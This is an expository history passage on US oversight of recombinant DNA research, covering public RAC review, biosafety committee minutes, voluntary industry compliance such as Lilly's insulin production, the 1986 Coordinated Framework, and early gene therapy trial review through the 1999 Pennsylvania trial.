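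Public comment again had a mixed effect in 1996, when NIH proposed to abolish the RAC. The Institute of Medicine reports that public resistance saved the committee. But NIH still ended the committee's role in approving individual gene therapy protocols.

### The only public review of gene therapy

The Institute of Medicine found in 2014 that the RAC was the only gene therapy oversight body that reviewed protocols in public. The FDA kept its reviews closed until it licensed a product, and institutional review boards met in private. The RAC's meetings were webcast, and NIH later posted the transcripts. All the committee's correspondence with investigators also went into the public record.

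The Institute gives two purposes for reviewing protocols in public. One was to inform other scientists, so that they could take new findings and ethical considerations into account in their own research. The other was to make the public more aware of gene therapy, build trust in it, and give people a voice in the review.

Open meetings and records are enough to inform scientists, who can learn from a transcript without speaking at the meeting. Giving people a voice requires participation, and trust depends on whether they think anyone listens. NORD's *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*, a page from an American organisation for people with rare diseases, credits the RAC's transparency with making public acceptance of the technology possible. Transparency probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of useful products and a good safety record.

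The share of protocols that the committee discussed in public also fell, from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012.

### Minutes of the local committees

FACA did not apply to the local biosafety committees (IBCs), which advise their own institutions, so public access to them depended on the NIH Guidelines. The 1976 recommendation about minutes later became a requirement. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007), submitted to Congress, quotes the rule that an institution "shall make available to the public" all IBC minutes on request. NIH encouraged institutions to open IBC meetings to the public but did not require it.

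The Institute of Medicine says that IBCs meet in private. This is usually true, but the University at Buffalo's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* says that anyone who gives enough notice may attend, except when the committee discusses privileged information such as the details of unfunded grant applications.

In January 2004, Edward Hammond, who directed the Sunshine Project, tested the rule on minutes by faxing IBCs across the country to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) says he contacted 390 committees. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* gives 439, perhaps because the project added more later.

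*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that 82% of public universities, 79% of private universities and 45% of biotechnology companies eventually replied. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research. The Sunshine Project concluded that fewer than 5% of the committees gave the public adequate oversight. The project used its own standard of adequacy, so the response rates are better evidence.

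Some responses were worse than the totals suggest. Tulane University had no minutes because its committee had worked by telephone and e-mail until 2004. Rockefeller University had reviewed 161 protocols in four and a half years but provided the minutes of only one meeting. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii at Manoa sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted that he had written them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

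NIH officials and some committees replied that universities had misunderstood loosely worded rules. Such a misunderstanding could explain why a committee met by e-mail, but it does not excuse making up the records afterwards. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell a careful committee from one that never meets. Missing minutes do not prove that a laboratory was unsafe, however, since a careful committee may keep poor records.

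Hammond's requests changed how some committees worked. He filed his first complaint with NIH on May 3, 2004, and eleven days later NIH sent every committee a memo, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson 2004), about keeping minutes and giving the public access to them. Tulane and Rockefeller told Field that their committees began meeting in person after NIH issued its guidance. Openness gave Hammond influence without much participation, since he mainly asked for records.

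Two years later, Hammond asked every registered IBC for three years of minutes. He chose 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories and compared their minutes with public lists of federal grants. Only two institutions' minutes showed a review of every grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. Hammond presented this as a 2% success rate, but 32 of the institutions had no such grants in the lists. Still, 55 of the other 68 had minutes covering fewer than half of the grants, including 27 whose minutes covered none.

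Other researchers also found problems when they surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that responded did not train their members, and many approved research without involving the full committee. These surveys are useful because Hammond wanted fewer laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens and might be suspected of looking for failures.

Access was still poor in October 2021, although NIH had been explaining the rule for seventeen years. Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes that month, and none had provided any after six weeks. Four eventually sent minutes and invited a reporter to a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. This was a small sample from one area, and universities elsewhere answered faster.

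On March 28, 2025, NIH announced that institutions would have to post their approved IBC minutes publicly, starting with meetings held that June (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). This should help a great deal with slow replies, because nobody has to request the minutes any more. It will help less if the minutes contain little detail. In Hammond's 2006 sample, 73% of the institutions did not routinely name the organisms in their minutes, although NIH had told them to. The new rule also depends on the Guidelines, which a 2026 draft policy would replace.

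### Delay

Scientists often complained that public procedures slowed them down. The 1976 Guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years while NIH worked on a revision and held hearings. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had been among the first to urge caution, worried that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. The process also took up officials' time. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half of his working time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978.

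Open meetings caused only part of the delay. Fredrickson thought that the last round of review in 1978, which included a public hearing, added only a few weeks. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the research back by two or three years at most. Much of that delay may have come from the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, which would have slowed a closed committee too.

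Public comment may even have prevented some delay. In 1977 a plaintiff sued to stop Rowe and Martin's polyoma experiment. A court ruled for NIH in March 1978 because the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences of such research in its environmental impact statement. NIH had ordered the statement partly because commenters asked for it, although officials also knew that the law might require it. NIH later lost the frost bacteria case, for which it had not done a proper assessment.

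### Scientific priority and secrecy

Scientists get credit for publishing a result first, so they may not want to show their data to a committee that meets in public. In 1988, the RAC approved its first human gene transfer protocol, a plan to put a marker gene into patients. The committee had asked for safety data, but the investigators were reluctant to provide it because they feared they would then have trouble publishing. Their reluctance delayed the approval.

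The case shows that the fear was real, but not that any journal would have rejected the paper. It also shows that the committee needed the data because patients would bear the risk. Yi finds that the pause in research during the 1970s made it harder to settle who had invented gene cloning. But that problem came from postponing experiments and would have arisen even if every meeting had been closed. NIH argued that open review helped researchers because they could build on what others had learned instead of repeating it.

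Some biosafety officers worry more about security and harassment. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she favoured transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety. In Hammond's experience of more than 1,000 requests for records, institutions could satisfy security concerns by blacking out a few details, such as room numbers and descriptions of alarm systems.

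To protect researchers' identities, the Medical College of Georgia replaced their names in its institutional biosafety committee minutes with numbers. Boston University has gone further than most institutions by voluntarily posting all its committee's minutes, even though its laboratories study Ebola. Its example suggests that many institutions could publish much more than they do.

### Speaking in front of an audience

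People may also be less frank when outsiders are listening. NYU Langone Health was clearly nervous about a visiting reporter from Undark. Its committee met entirely online, but the reporter had to watch from a conference room with a communications officer and someone from the legal department. The scientists who planned the K-12 risk tests let their fear of public controversy affect the choice of bacteria, but outsiders could learn this only because a transcript existed.

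Open-meeting rules also cannot stop people from talking elsewhere, as Rutter and Stetten did when they discussed the San Francisco breach by telephone. If officials speak frankly only by telephone, even a complete public record may omit important discussions.

RAC members were willing to disagree openly. In April 1976 they voted eight to four to lower the containment for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, and they later split over the frost bacteria. Local committees could also be frank in front of visitors. While Undark's reporter watched Columbia University's committee, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them from mixing.

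## Voluntary compliance by private companies

The NIH Guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, so the public had no right under them to see the minutes of those companies' biosafety committees. Talbot notes that the 1976 version did not mention private industry. After bills to cover companies failed in Congress, NIH invited companies to follow the guidelines voluntarily. Eli Lilly asked for the RAC's approval before it grew insulin-producing bacteria in bulk, and dozens of companies registered biosafety committees. But in the late 1980s, about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research still had not registered one.

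*Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the British, West German and Swiss guidelines applied to all recombinant DNA research, regardless of who funded it. The French and Japanese guidelines, like the American ones, formally covered only government-funded work.

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for the principle that institutions without NIH funding should have to comply with the NIH Guidelines, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI.

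### How the scheme worked

Part VI let a company follow much the same procedure as a university, with extra protection for its secrets.

1. The company set up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and could send NIH the list of members. NIH checked that the committee met the requirements of the Guidelines.
2. The committee reviewed the company's projects. The company could also register experiments with NIH, ask what a rule meant, and have NIH certify new combinations of bacteria and DNA carriers.
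3. Before submitting documents, the company could ask a government official whether the Freedom of Information Act would force NIH to release them. This law opens federal records to anyone who asks, but exempts trade secrets. If the official thought NIH would have to release the documents, the company got them back.
4. If the company wanted an exception or some other approval that involved secret information, NIH consulted it about the wording of the public notice. The RAC then discussed the application in a closed session.
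5. For most work in volumes above ten litres, the company asked for the NIH Director's approval.

A company could stop at any of these steps, or never start, without breaking a federal rule.

### The ten-litre rule

The 1978 Guidelines prohibited cultures of more than ten litres unless the DNA was "rigorously characterized" and known to contain no harmful sequences. NIH decided whether a project met that standard. Companies had to apply again each time they moved a project to a larger vessel, which many people in industry considered unnecessary.

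Irving Johnson, a vice president of Lilly's research laboratories, says in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that industry never thought the ten-litre limit on cultures reasonable. By his account, the people who set it chose that volume because it was about the most that ordinary laboratory centrifuges could conveniently handle. Nobody had suggested that a safe organism became more dangerous in a bigger tank. Drug companies had long experience of containing much larger cultures, but few people with that experience had attended Asilomar.

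Volume matters if the organism's safety is in doubt. At a billion bacteria per millilitre, ten litres hold about ten trillion cells. The 1976 standard for weakened bacteria allowed one cell in 100 million to keep the foreign DNA under natural conditions. At that rate, spilling all ten litres would leave about 100,000 cells with the foreign DNA, and spilling 2,000 litres would leave 20 million. The larger number makes no difference if the cells are harmless, so Johnson's argument works only once someone has shown that they are. NIH's requirement to characterise the DNA served that purpose.

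The RAC soon asked companies for less information. Under procedures it adopted in September 1979, applicants had to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment. In April 1980, NIH published containment levels for large-scale work and recommended that companies appoint a biological safety officer and monitor the health of staff whose work required P3 containment. In September 1980, the RAC stopped asking for details of the equipment. Applicants instead named the containment level, and their own biosafety committees judged whether the plant met it. The RAC continued to review the biology.

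By 1984, large-scale work needed only the local committee's review. Later versions of the NIH Guidelines relaxed the requirements further for familiar organisms. *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* recommends the least demanding of four containment levels for harmless strains whose parent organisms have a long record of safe industrial use.

### Human insulin

Lilly had been developing and making insulin since 1922. It extracted the hormone from pig and cattle pancreases it got from the meat industry, and in the early 1970s it began to worry that the supply would fall short. It hired Genentech, which Herbert Boyer had co-founded, to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech hired the City of Hope Medical Center in California to synthesise the gene.

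Insulin consists of two protein chains. Genentech's scientists put the genes for both into *E. coli* K-12, purified the chains the bacteria made, and joined them chemically. The partners announced their success on September 6, 1978. But they had made the hormone only on a laboratory scale, and Lilly could not supply patients from ten-litre cultures.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1979 | Lilly made the first application to the RAC for an exception to the ten-litre rule |
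| September 1979 | The RAC recommended approval |
| October 1979 | The NIH Director allowed Lilly to use 150-litre vessels |
| 1980 | NIH allowed 2,000-litre vessels |
| July 1980 | Lilly began clinical trials in Britain, and soon afterwards in West Germany, Greece and the United States |
| May 1982 | Lilly asked the FDA to approve the drug |
| Later in 1982 | The FDA approved it |
| By February 1983 | Lilly routinely used 10,000-gallon vessels, which hold about 38,000 litres |

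Lilly first applied seven months before Part VI existed, although it was not legally required to do so. For the 2,000-litre request, it gave the RAC its operating procedures and detailed engineering specifications for its equipment and monitoring systems. RAC representatives and NIH officials had visited the plant beforehand to see how Lilly would contain the bacteria. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, also inspected Lilly's facilities and published a favourable report.

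The committee was better qualified to judge the safety of the bacteria than that of the fermentation tanks. By 1979 it had evidence from Falmouth and the polyoma experiments that K-12 was a safe host. At a workshop in 1980, most specialists thought there was little or no risk that hormone-producing bacteria would settle in a person's gut and affect the body. But the RAC had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it recommended Lilly's first increase. In March 1980 its members were still unsure which federal or state safety rules covered ordinary fermentation plants. They therefore had to rely heavily on Lilly's own engineers.

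Lilly's application opened the way for others. Talbot lists growth hormone, interferon (a protein that cells make in response to viruses) and somatostatin (another hormone) among the products that companies voluntarily submitted and NIH approved for large-scale production.

### How many companies registered

Talbot reported in 1983 that 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with NIH. Later in the decade, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Biotechnology*, a report on biosafety committees. The report found that only about half of the companies that did recombinant DNA research had registered a committee.

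GAO also found that biosafety committees in both the public and private sectors had generally complied with the Guidelines. This is encouraging, but the companies that registered were the ones most likely to have been careful anyway. Unregistered companies may have followed the same rules without telling NIH, or ignored them. The proportion is also of companies rather than experiments, so if the largest companies were the most likely to register, the scheme covered more than half of the work.

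Registration was a small commitment. It told NIH who sat on the committee, but did not oblige the company to submit any project.

### Why companies complied

Companies often accept voluntary rules in the hope of avoiding a law, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered the threat of legislation one of two main pressures on the industry. That threat cannot fully explain why companies complied. Johnson says that Lilly halted its own recombinant DNA work during the 1974 moratorium, more than two years before members of Congress introduced the first bills. Companies also continued to register committees after those bills had failed. The Office expected the threat to weaken with time, since new companies would not remember when legislation had seemed inevitable, and might take shortcuts to catch up.

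The other main pressure was the possibility of a lawsuit. If an engineered organism injured somebody, a court deciding whether the company had been negligent would probably look to the NIH Guidelines for the standard of reasonable care. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly fall short of that standard, though one that had followed them might also fall short. The victim would still have to prove where the microbe came from, which is usually difficult, but an engineered strain might be distinctive enough to identify its maker.

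Liability probably influenced Lilly more than a start-up, because a large company has much to lose in court, while a small one can go bankrupt before compensating everyone it has harmed. The Office recognised this limit and added that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the injury is slight and spread over many people.

In some places the rules were mandatory. Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring private research to conform to the Guidelines, and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey, and Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts also made the Guidelines mandatory. New York State and Maryland had the most comprehensive laws, and Cambridge had its own ordinance. These laws gave companies a reason to comply, but they covered only a few areas, and by 1981 officials were taking little action under them. They also do not explain the best-known case, since Lilly built its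 American insulin plant in Indianapolis, which had no such law.

Universities that received NIH money had to follow the Guidelines even on projects that a company paid for. This requirement brought some commercial research under the Guidelines, but not the work that companies did in their own laboratories.

According to Yi, Stanford argued that its patent on gene splicing could also help control how people used the technique and keep it safe. But Yi finds little evidence in the commercial race to clone insulin that anyone was regulating the technique effectively.

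The need for FDA approval explains companies' compliance only indirectly, because the FDA did not make following the NIH Guidelines a condition of approving a drug. It focused on what patients would receive, and it treated drugs made with recombinant DNA as new even when they were identical to existing ones. Lilly used twelve tests to show that its product was human insulin. It also grew the bacteria without the insulin gene to find out whether traces of bacterial protein left after purification might provoke an immune reaction. This work did not answer the RAC's question of whether the bacteria were safe to grow in bulk, but FDA review meant that drug companies were used to documenting their methods for a government agency.

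Following the Guidelines was also fairly cheap for such companies. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the large-scale recommendations resembled what drug manufacturers already did to keep their products from becoming contaminated. The public argument had taken place before most companies invested heavily, so they could build the precautions into new plants instead of adding them to old ones. But the rules delayed some companies. Two European groups gained about a year's lead while the Guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, and some American drug companies had to wait until they had built better containment.

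In return, a company got some public trust and a say in the rules. Johnson writes that Lilly worked actively with NIH, the FDA and other companies to develop compliance procedures. Ten years after Asilomar, Richard Mahoney of the chemical company Monsanto told a symposium that business could help write the guidelines or oppose them, and that opposing them would make its job much harder. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, an account of the symposium, compares the companies' position with that of the scientists at Asilomar.

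Low cost, liability and public trust best explain Lilly's behaviour. They would have had less effect on a new company with few assets, no reputation to protect and no fermentation plant of its own, which may partly explain why so many companies never registered.

### Secret data, no inspections and no penalties

Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" at the committee's June 1980 meeting. She objected that the committee was giving companies a stamp of approval even though it had no authority to do anything. An investor or a neighbour might take the RAC's recommendation to mean that the government was supervising a plant, even though NIH could not make the company follow its plan.

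NIH did not want that authority. Fredrickson told the same meeting that the agency was not a regulator and had to avoid becoming one. Most speakers wanted the agencies that already regulated industry to take over, but those agencies were not ready. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, expected to need about two years to decide on a policy. A recent Supreme Court decision also limited OSHA to setting standards against significant risks, and the risks of recombinant DNA were hypothetical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate new chemical substances, but its officials had given conflicting answers on whether a living organism could be one.

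The best defence of the voluntary scheme is that, for several years, most companies would otherwise have had no federal review of their laboratory work. The RAC at least got Lilly to describe its equipment and show visitors its plant. King's objection still has force, because misleading approval can be worse than none if it makes regulators feel less need to act.

NIH inspected very little. It approved some early applications on condition that it could inspect the plant, and it carried out at least one inspection. From September 1980, RAC members could visit a company to gather information but not to enforce anything. NIH would have had no grant to withdraw if they had found a violation.

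The Office of Technology Assessment reported no evidence of industrial noncompliance in 1981, and its 1984 study found no publicised cases. This is weak evidence that companies followed the rules, because so few people were looking for violations. NIH had been slow to discover even the San Francisco breach, which happened in a laboratory it funded, and a violation inside a private company would have been harder to find.

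Secrecy weakened the RAC's review of industrial applications. A company could withhold information it considered a trade secret even when the government's officer disagreed. Some RAC members objected to discussing these applications behind closed doors and stayed away, so the committee lost some of its expertise in the sessions where outsiders could not make up for it. The absence of even one member could matter. The RAC once rejected an application because a single member happened to know that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison, a fact the applicant had not mentioned.

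The members who stayed away acted on principle, but their protest probably made the review worse. Companies had reason to want secrecy, since a competitor could learn a manufacturing process from a public file. A better compromise would have been to close only the discussion of equipment and processes, and to discuss in public which organism the company was using and what gene it carried. Those facts mattered most to the neighbours, and a company would often have to disclose them anyway to get a patent.

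The RAC filled the most obvious gap in its knowledge by adding a fermentation expert in 1981, but by then it had already made the companies' own committees responsible for judging equipment.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

The National Academies reported that by the middle of the decade several companies had bypassed the RAC and taken their proposals directly to the agencies with legal power over the products they hoped to sell. The RAC met only four times a year and knew much more about biomedical research than about manufacturing or ecology. Bernadine Healy, who had worked in the White House science office, said that the committee was neither equipped nor eager to review commercial products for the whole government.

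On June 26, 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which it had issued in draft on December 31, 1984. The policy used existing laws, so Congress did not have to pass a new one. Each agency would regulate engineered products much as it regulated similar products made by older methods.

- The FDA covered drugs, vaccines, medical devices and food additives.
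- The EPA covered pesticides and certain microbes that people would use in the environment.
- The Department of Agriculture covered plants, animals and microbes important to farming.
- OSHA covered the safety of workers.
- NIH continued to cover the research it funded.

A new committee of officials coordinated the agencies but could not overrule them.

Unlike the RAC, these agencies could compel a company to comply even if it had never accepted a federal grant. Before a company could sell an engineered vaccine, for example, the FDA had to license both the product and the factory. It inspected the factory before granting the licenses and tested each batch afterwards.

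But the new arrangement was based on products, and each law had its own limits. The FDA's manufacturing rules protected the people who took a drug, and probably did not allow the agency to act on risks to a factory's workers or neighbours. A company could also do a good deal of laboratory research before it had a product for anyone to regulate. The public also learned less, because the FDA reviewed unlicensed products in private. The RAC had often reviewed companies' work in closed sessions, but some part of the review, such as the notice of an application, was usually public.

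NIH wrote in *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) that many organisations with no NIH funding for recombinant DNA research chose to follow the NIH Guidelines. It said they recognised the Guidelines as a way to work safely and give the public confidence. This may be true, but the explanation also reflects well on NIH.

### Private gene therapy trials

Gene therapy was an exception to the move away from the RAC. Both the committee and the FDA claimed authority over trials in the mid-1980s, and the FDA later became the only body that could approve them. A company with no NIH money could in theory have dealt with the FDA alone. But as late as 2013, nearly all gene therapy protocols still went through the RAC's initial review, according to an NIH official the Institute of Medicine consulted for its 2014 report.

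The Institute's own explanation shows that companies often had little choice about these submissions, many of which it describes as voluntary. Any institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research had to send its gene therapy trials to the RAC, including trials that a company sponsored. Lilly could make insulin in its own factory, but a company testing a gene therapy needed doctors and patients, usually found at university hospitals that depended on NIH grants.

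## Public review of gene therapy trials

By 1982 the RAC had much less to do, because NIH had exempted most laboratory cloning from the Guidelines. The committee turned to gene therapy and wrote a list of questions for researchers who wanted to put engineered genes into patients. By 1995 it had reviewed more than 100 proposals. NIH then ended the committee's power to approve trials. In 1999 a teenager died in a gene therapy trial. The trial's leaders had dropped a procedure that the committee had asked for, and had not told the committee about the change.

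### *Splicing Life*

In July 1980, Jewish, Catholic and Protestant organisations complained to President Carter that no government body was overseeing genetic engineering adequately or dealing with its ethical questions. The President's Commission, a federal panel on ethics in medicine and research, took up the complaint. Its report *Splicing Life* (1982) covered the genetic engineering of human beings, a subject that the organisers of the Asilomar conference had excluded.

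The Commission found nothing intrinsically wrong with splicing human genes, but it treated two kinds of gene therapy very differently. Somatic-cell therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germ-line therapy changes reproductive cells, so later generations do inherit it. The Commission thought somatic therapy was much like any other new treatment and that ordinary ethical standards were enough for it. It wanted especially close scrutiny of inheritable changes. It was also uneasy about attempts to improve healthy people, because the line between treatment and enhancement is subjective.

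The Commission recommended that the RAC start to consider the intended uses of gene splicing, as well as what might go wrong in a laboratory. It also argued that scientists should not dominate the review, because knowing the size of a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable or who should bear it. The Commission thought the public could generally rely on experts who largely agreed with each other, had not become "experts" through politics, and had no serious conflict of interest. Many of those who knew most about gene splicing had such a conflict, since they did the research or had started companies.

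The Commission therefore wanted the RAC's successor to be independent of NIH. One of its suggestions was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, possibly with a majority of nonscientists. At a minimum, it said, the new body should be able to require federal agencies to publish its recommendations and either adopt them or explain why they had not.

NIH extended the RAC's role to include gene therapy. On April 11, 1983, the day it voted for the smaller frost experiment, the RAC agreed to help NIH respond to the report. A year later the NIH Director, James Wyngaarden, approved a plan for a special working group to review gene therapy proposals before the full committee did. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, note that NIH's offer to review these proposals forestalled a new regulatory agency for human genetics,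 which several leaders in Congress wanted. NIH therefore continued to both fund and review the research.

### The Points to Consider

The Working Group on Human Gene Therapy, which NIH later renamed the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee, first met on October 12, 1984, with the ethicist LeRoy Walters as chairman. It had four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts on public policy. Scientists and doctors were a minority, which was never the case on the RAC itself. Two members had worked on *Splicing Life*, Alexander Capron as director of the Commission's staff and the geneticist Arno Motulsky as a commissioner.

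At that first meeting, the group discussed a 13-page draft of what became the Points to Consider, a set of questions that researchers would have to answer before the RAC reviewed their trial. The final version had more than 100 questions. The Pink Sheet's *NIH rDNA Human Gene Therapy "Points to Consider" Draft Document* describes the questions in the October draft.

- How had the researchers characterised the inserted gene and the vector (the carrier, often a disabled virus, that takes the gene into cells), and how would they show that the material was free of contaminants?
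- What side effects might the treatment have, and how would its cost compare with that of other treatments?
- Who was paying for the research, publicly or privately, and did the researchers intend to patent the results?
- Might the treatment affect the patient's reproductive cells?
- What would success mean for medicine and for later research?

Several of these questions, including those about money and patents, went beyond the federal rules that protected people in research. Those rules required an IRB to consider whether a patient understood the risks.

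The working group left its position on germ-line therapy until late. The document went out for public comment in January 1985 and drew 15 responses, mostly about technical details. On April 1, during a lunch break, Capron, the biologist Susan Gottesman and the ethicist James Childress wrote a paragraph stating that the RAC would not "at present" consider germ-line proposals. The RAC approved an expanded version in May. The policy covered only deliberate changes, so it did not automatically apply to a somatic treatment that accidentally reached the reproductive cells. It also did not forbid privately funded germ-line work. The paragraph stayed in the document, with small changes, until 2019.

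NIH published the Points to Consider in August 1985, before anyone had submitted a protocol for a human trial. The group that drafted it had been in a hurry. Martin Cline's unauthorised experiments were only four years old, and one member, Maurice Mahoney of Yale, had said at the first meeting that protocols would reach NIH within weeks if they were not there already. The National Academies reported in their account of the 1985 symposium that researchers expected to begin trials in 1986. Trials began several years later than that, which gave the committee more time than it had expected.

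Because the questions were written early, researchers knew which animal experiments they would have to do, and reviewers could hold every team to a standard that had not been written for any particular team. At a RAC meeting in 1991, according to NIH minutes, a reviewer objected to a proposed treatment for ovarian cancer because the researchers had tested it only on loose tumour cells in mice. The Points to Consider required the most appropriate animal model, and he wanted tests on mice with established tumours before the RAC approved the trial. Without the written standard, the researchers could have dismissed his objection as one scientist's preference.

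W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist, served on the working group that wrote the review questions, and he revised the wording on germ-line therapy. He was also among the first to bring gene therapy data to the committee for review. His help probably made the questions more realistic, but he expected to have to answer them himself.

### The first protocols

A gene therapy proposal went to the university's IRB and biosafety committee, then to Walters's subcommittee and the full RAC, and finally to the NIH Director for approval. The FDA carried out its own review in private.

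In the first proposal to go through this process, Steven Rosenberg and his colleagues sought to use a marker gene, which lets researchers recognise altered cells after returning them to a patient but does not treat disease. The Institute of Medicine dates the approval to 1988, but Walters and colleagues place a review of the protocol in January 1989, and Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, also date the first review to 1989. The investigators were reluctant to share unpublished safety data, and the resulting delay may explain the different dates.

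The committee had strong reason to insist on those data because a marker gene does not benefit the patient who carries it, so the prospect of a cure could not justify an unknown risk. Patients also could not give informed consent to a risk that the reviewers had been unable to examine.

The next protocol the RAC approved was for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), an inherited condition that leaves children almost defenceless against infection. Some of these children lack a working gene for the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA). Researchers planned to take cells from a patient, add a working copy of the gene, and return the cells. They treated the first child in 1990. The RAC stayed involved after approving the trial, and the agenda for a 1991 meeting included a public update on it.

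### How the committee lost its approval power

Reviewing every trial individually made sense while each one raised new questions. By the early 1990s many protocols resembled ones the committee had already seen, and the number of protocols was growing fast. A trial at several hospitals might need approval from several IRBs and biosafety committees as well as the RAC and the FDA. In 1992 NIH let doctors treat individual patients on compassionate grounds without the usual review, and in 1993 it introduced a faster review for some protocols.

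The FDA had meanwhile built its own expertise. It first claimed authority over gene therapy in 1984 and published its own "Points to Consider" in 1991. Unlike the RAC, it could order a trial to stop. BioCentury's *Recombinant DNA Advisory, Committee regulatory update* (1994) reported that in September 1994 the RAC considered a plan to send all protocols directly to the FDA.

NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group's report, states that by 1995 the RAC had recommended 113 protocols for approval and the feared dangers to health and the environment had not appeared. On March 6 of that year, the committee voted to stop reviewing trials that raised no new issues, and the NIH Director, Harold Varmus, agreed in April. Under the Federal Register (1995) notice of the change, the FDA would consider the RAC's recommendations and complete the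 review, and the RAC would no longer have to review minor changes to trials.

Varmus then asked a committee under Inder Verma, a gene therapy researcher at the Salk Institute, what the RAC should do in future. Verma's group recommended that the RAC keep reviewing novel protocols in public, such as those with new types of virus, new diseases or vulnerable patients. The group thought gene therapy was still different enough from other research to deserve public scrutiny.

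In July 1996 Varmus, who had served on the group that wrote the Points to Consider, went further and proposed abolishing the RAC. NIH argued that it had always given up oversight of each part of the field as that part matured. This was true of laboratory cloning and of outdoor releases, which NIH had left to other agencies in 1991. But gene therapy was much less mature, and none of the hundreds of trials begun by 2000 had yet produced an approved treatment.

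Abolishing the RAC would have ended the only public review of gene therapy trials. The FDA could not have replaced it, because the law required the agency to keep applications confidential. The public protests that saved the committee were justified for this reason, even if the committee duplicated the FDA's work. NIH kept the RAC as a forum for discussion but ended its approval role in October 1997.

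Under the new system, researchers could enrol patients as soon as they had permission from the FDA, their IRB and their biosafety committee. NIH still required them to submit their protocols, and the RAC discussed about one in ten in public, but the discussion could come after the trial had started. The FDA had to decide on an application within 30 days and sometimes did so before the RAC had seen the protocol.

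NIH's working group later thought that the RAC's loss of approval power had probably done harm. It made service on the committee less attractive and suggested to researchers that the RAC's advice was unimportant. The committee could also no longer set policy by approving some types of trial and rejecting others. But when the working group pressed RAC members on whether they wanted the power back, they mainly wanted a guarantee that no patient would enter a novel trial before the committee had discussed it.

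### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. Boys with no working enzyme often fall into a coma within days of birth, and half of babies with this early form die in their first month. Gelsinger had a milder form, which he controlled with drugs and a restricted diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania led by Mark Batshaw, with James Wilson and Steven Raper. The researchers disabled an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds and other illnesses, so that it could not multiply. They then put a working OTC gene into the virus and infused it into an artery that feeds the liver.

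The trial tested safety, and nobody expected it to cure him. The researchers had asked families affected by the disease whom they should treat first, and a panel unanimously chose stable adults, who could consent for themselves. The FDA asked whether dying infants might be more suitable, since they had less to lose. The researchers answered that it would be hard to tell whether a sick baby had died from the treatment or the disease. Both positions were reasonable. Treating stable adults gave better scientific information and more meaningful consent, but it exposed fairly healthy people to the risk.

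The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999) record that when the RAC reviewed the protocol in December 1995, the researchers gave it data showing that the vector corrected the defect in mice and temporarily inflamed their livers. The committee also saw results from rhesus monkeys, some of which had died at high doses. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers infuse the vector into a vein instead of delivering it directly to the liver.

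The FDA then asked where the virus went after an infusion into a vein. In mice it spread widely and reached the ovaries, where traces persisted for 90 days. The FDA put the application on hold because the RAC's policy at the time treated any sign of a vector in the reproductive organs as an "absolute stop". When the researchers infused baboons through the liver artery, they found no such spread. They and the FDA concluded that the artery was safer.

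So the RAC's condition about the vein conflicted with its policy on inheritable changes, and the FDA followed the policy. The choice was defensible, but neither the researchers nor the FDA referred the matter back to the committee. Batshaw apologised to the RAC in December 1999, and Wilson called the failure to do so an oversight. The trial also used a newer version of the vector than most of the studies that had supported the original application. Animal tests suggested that the newer version was safer.

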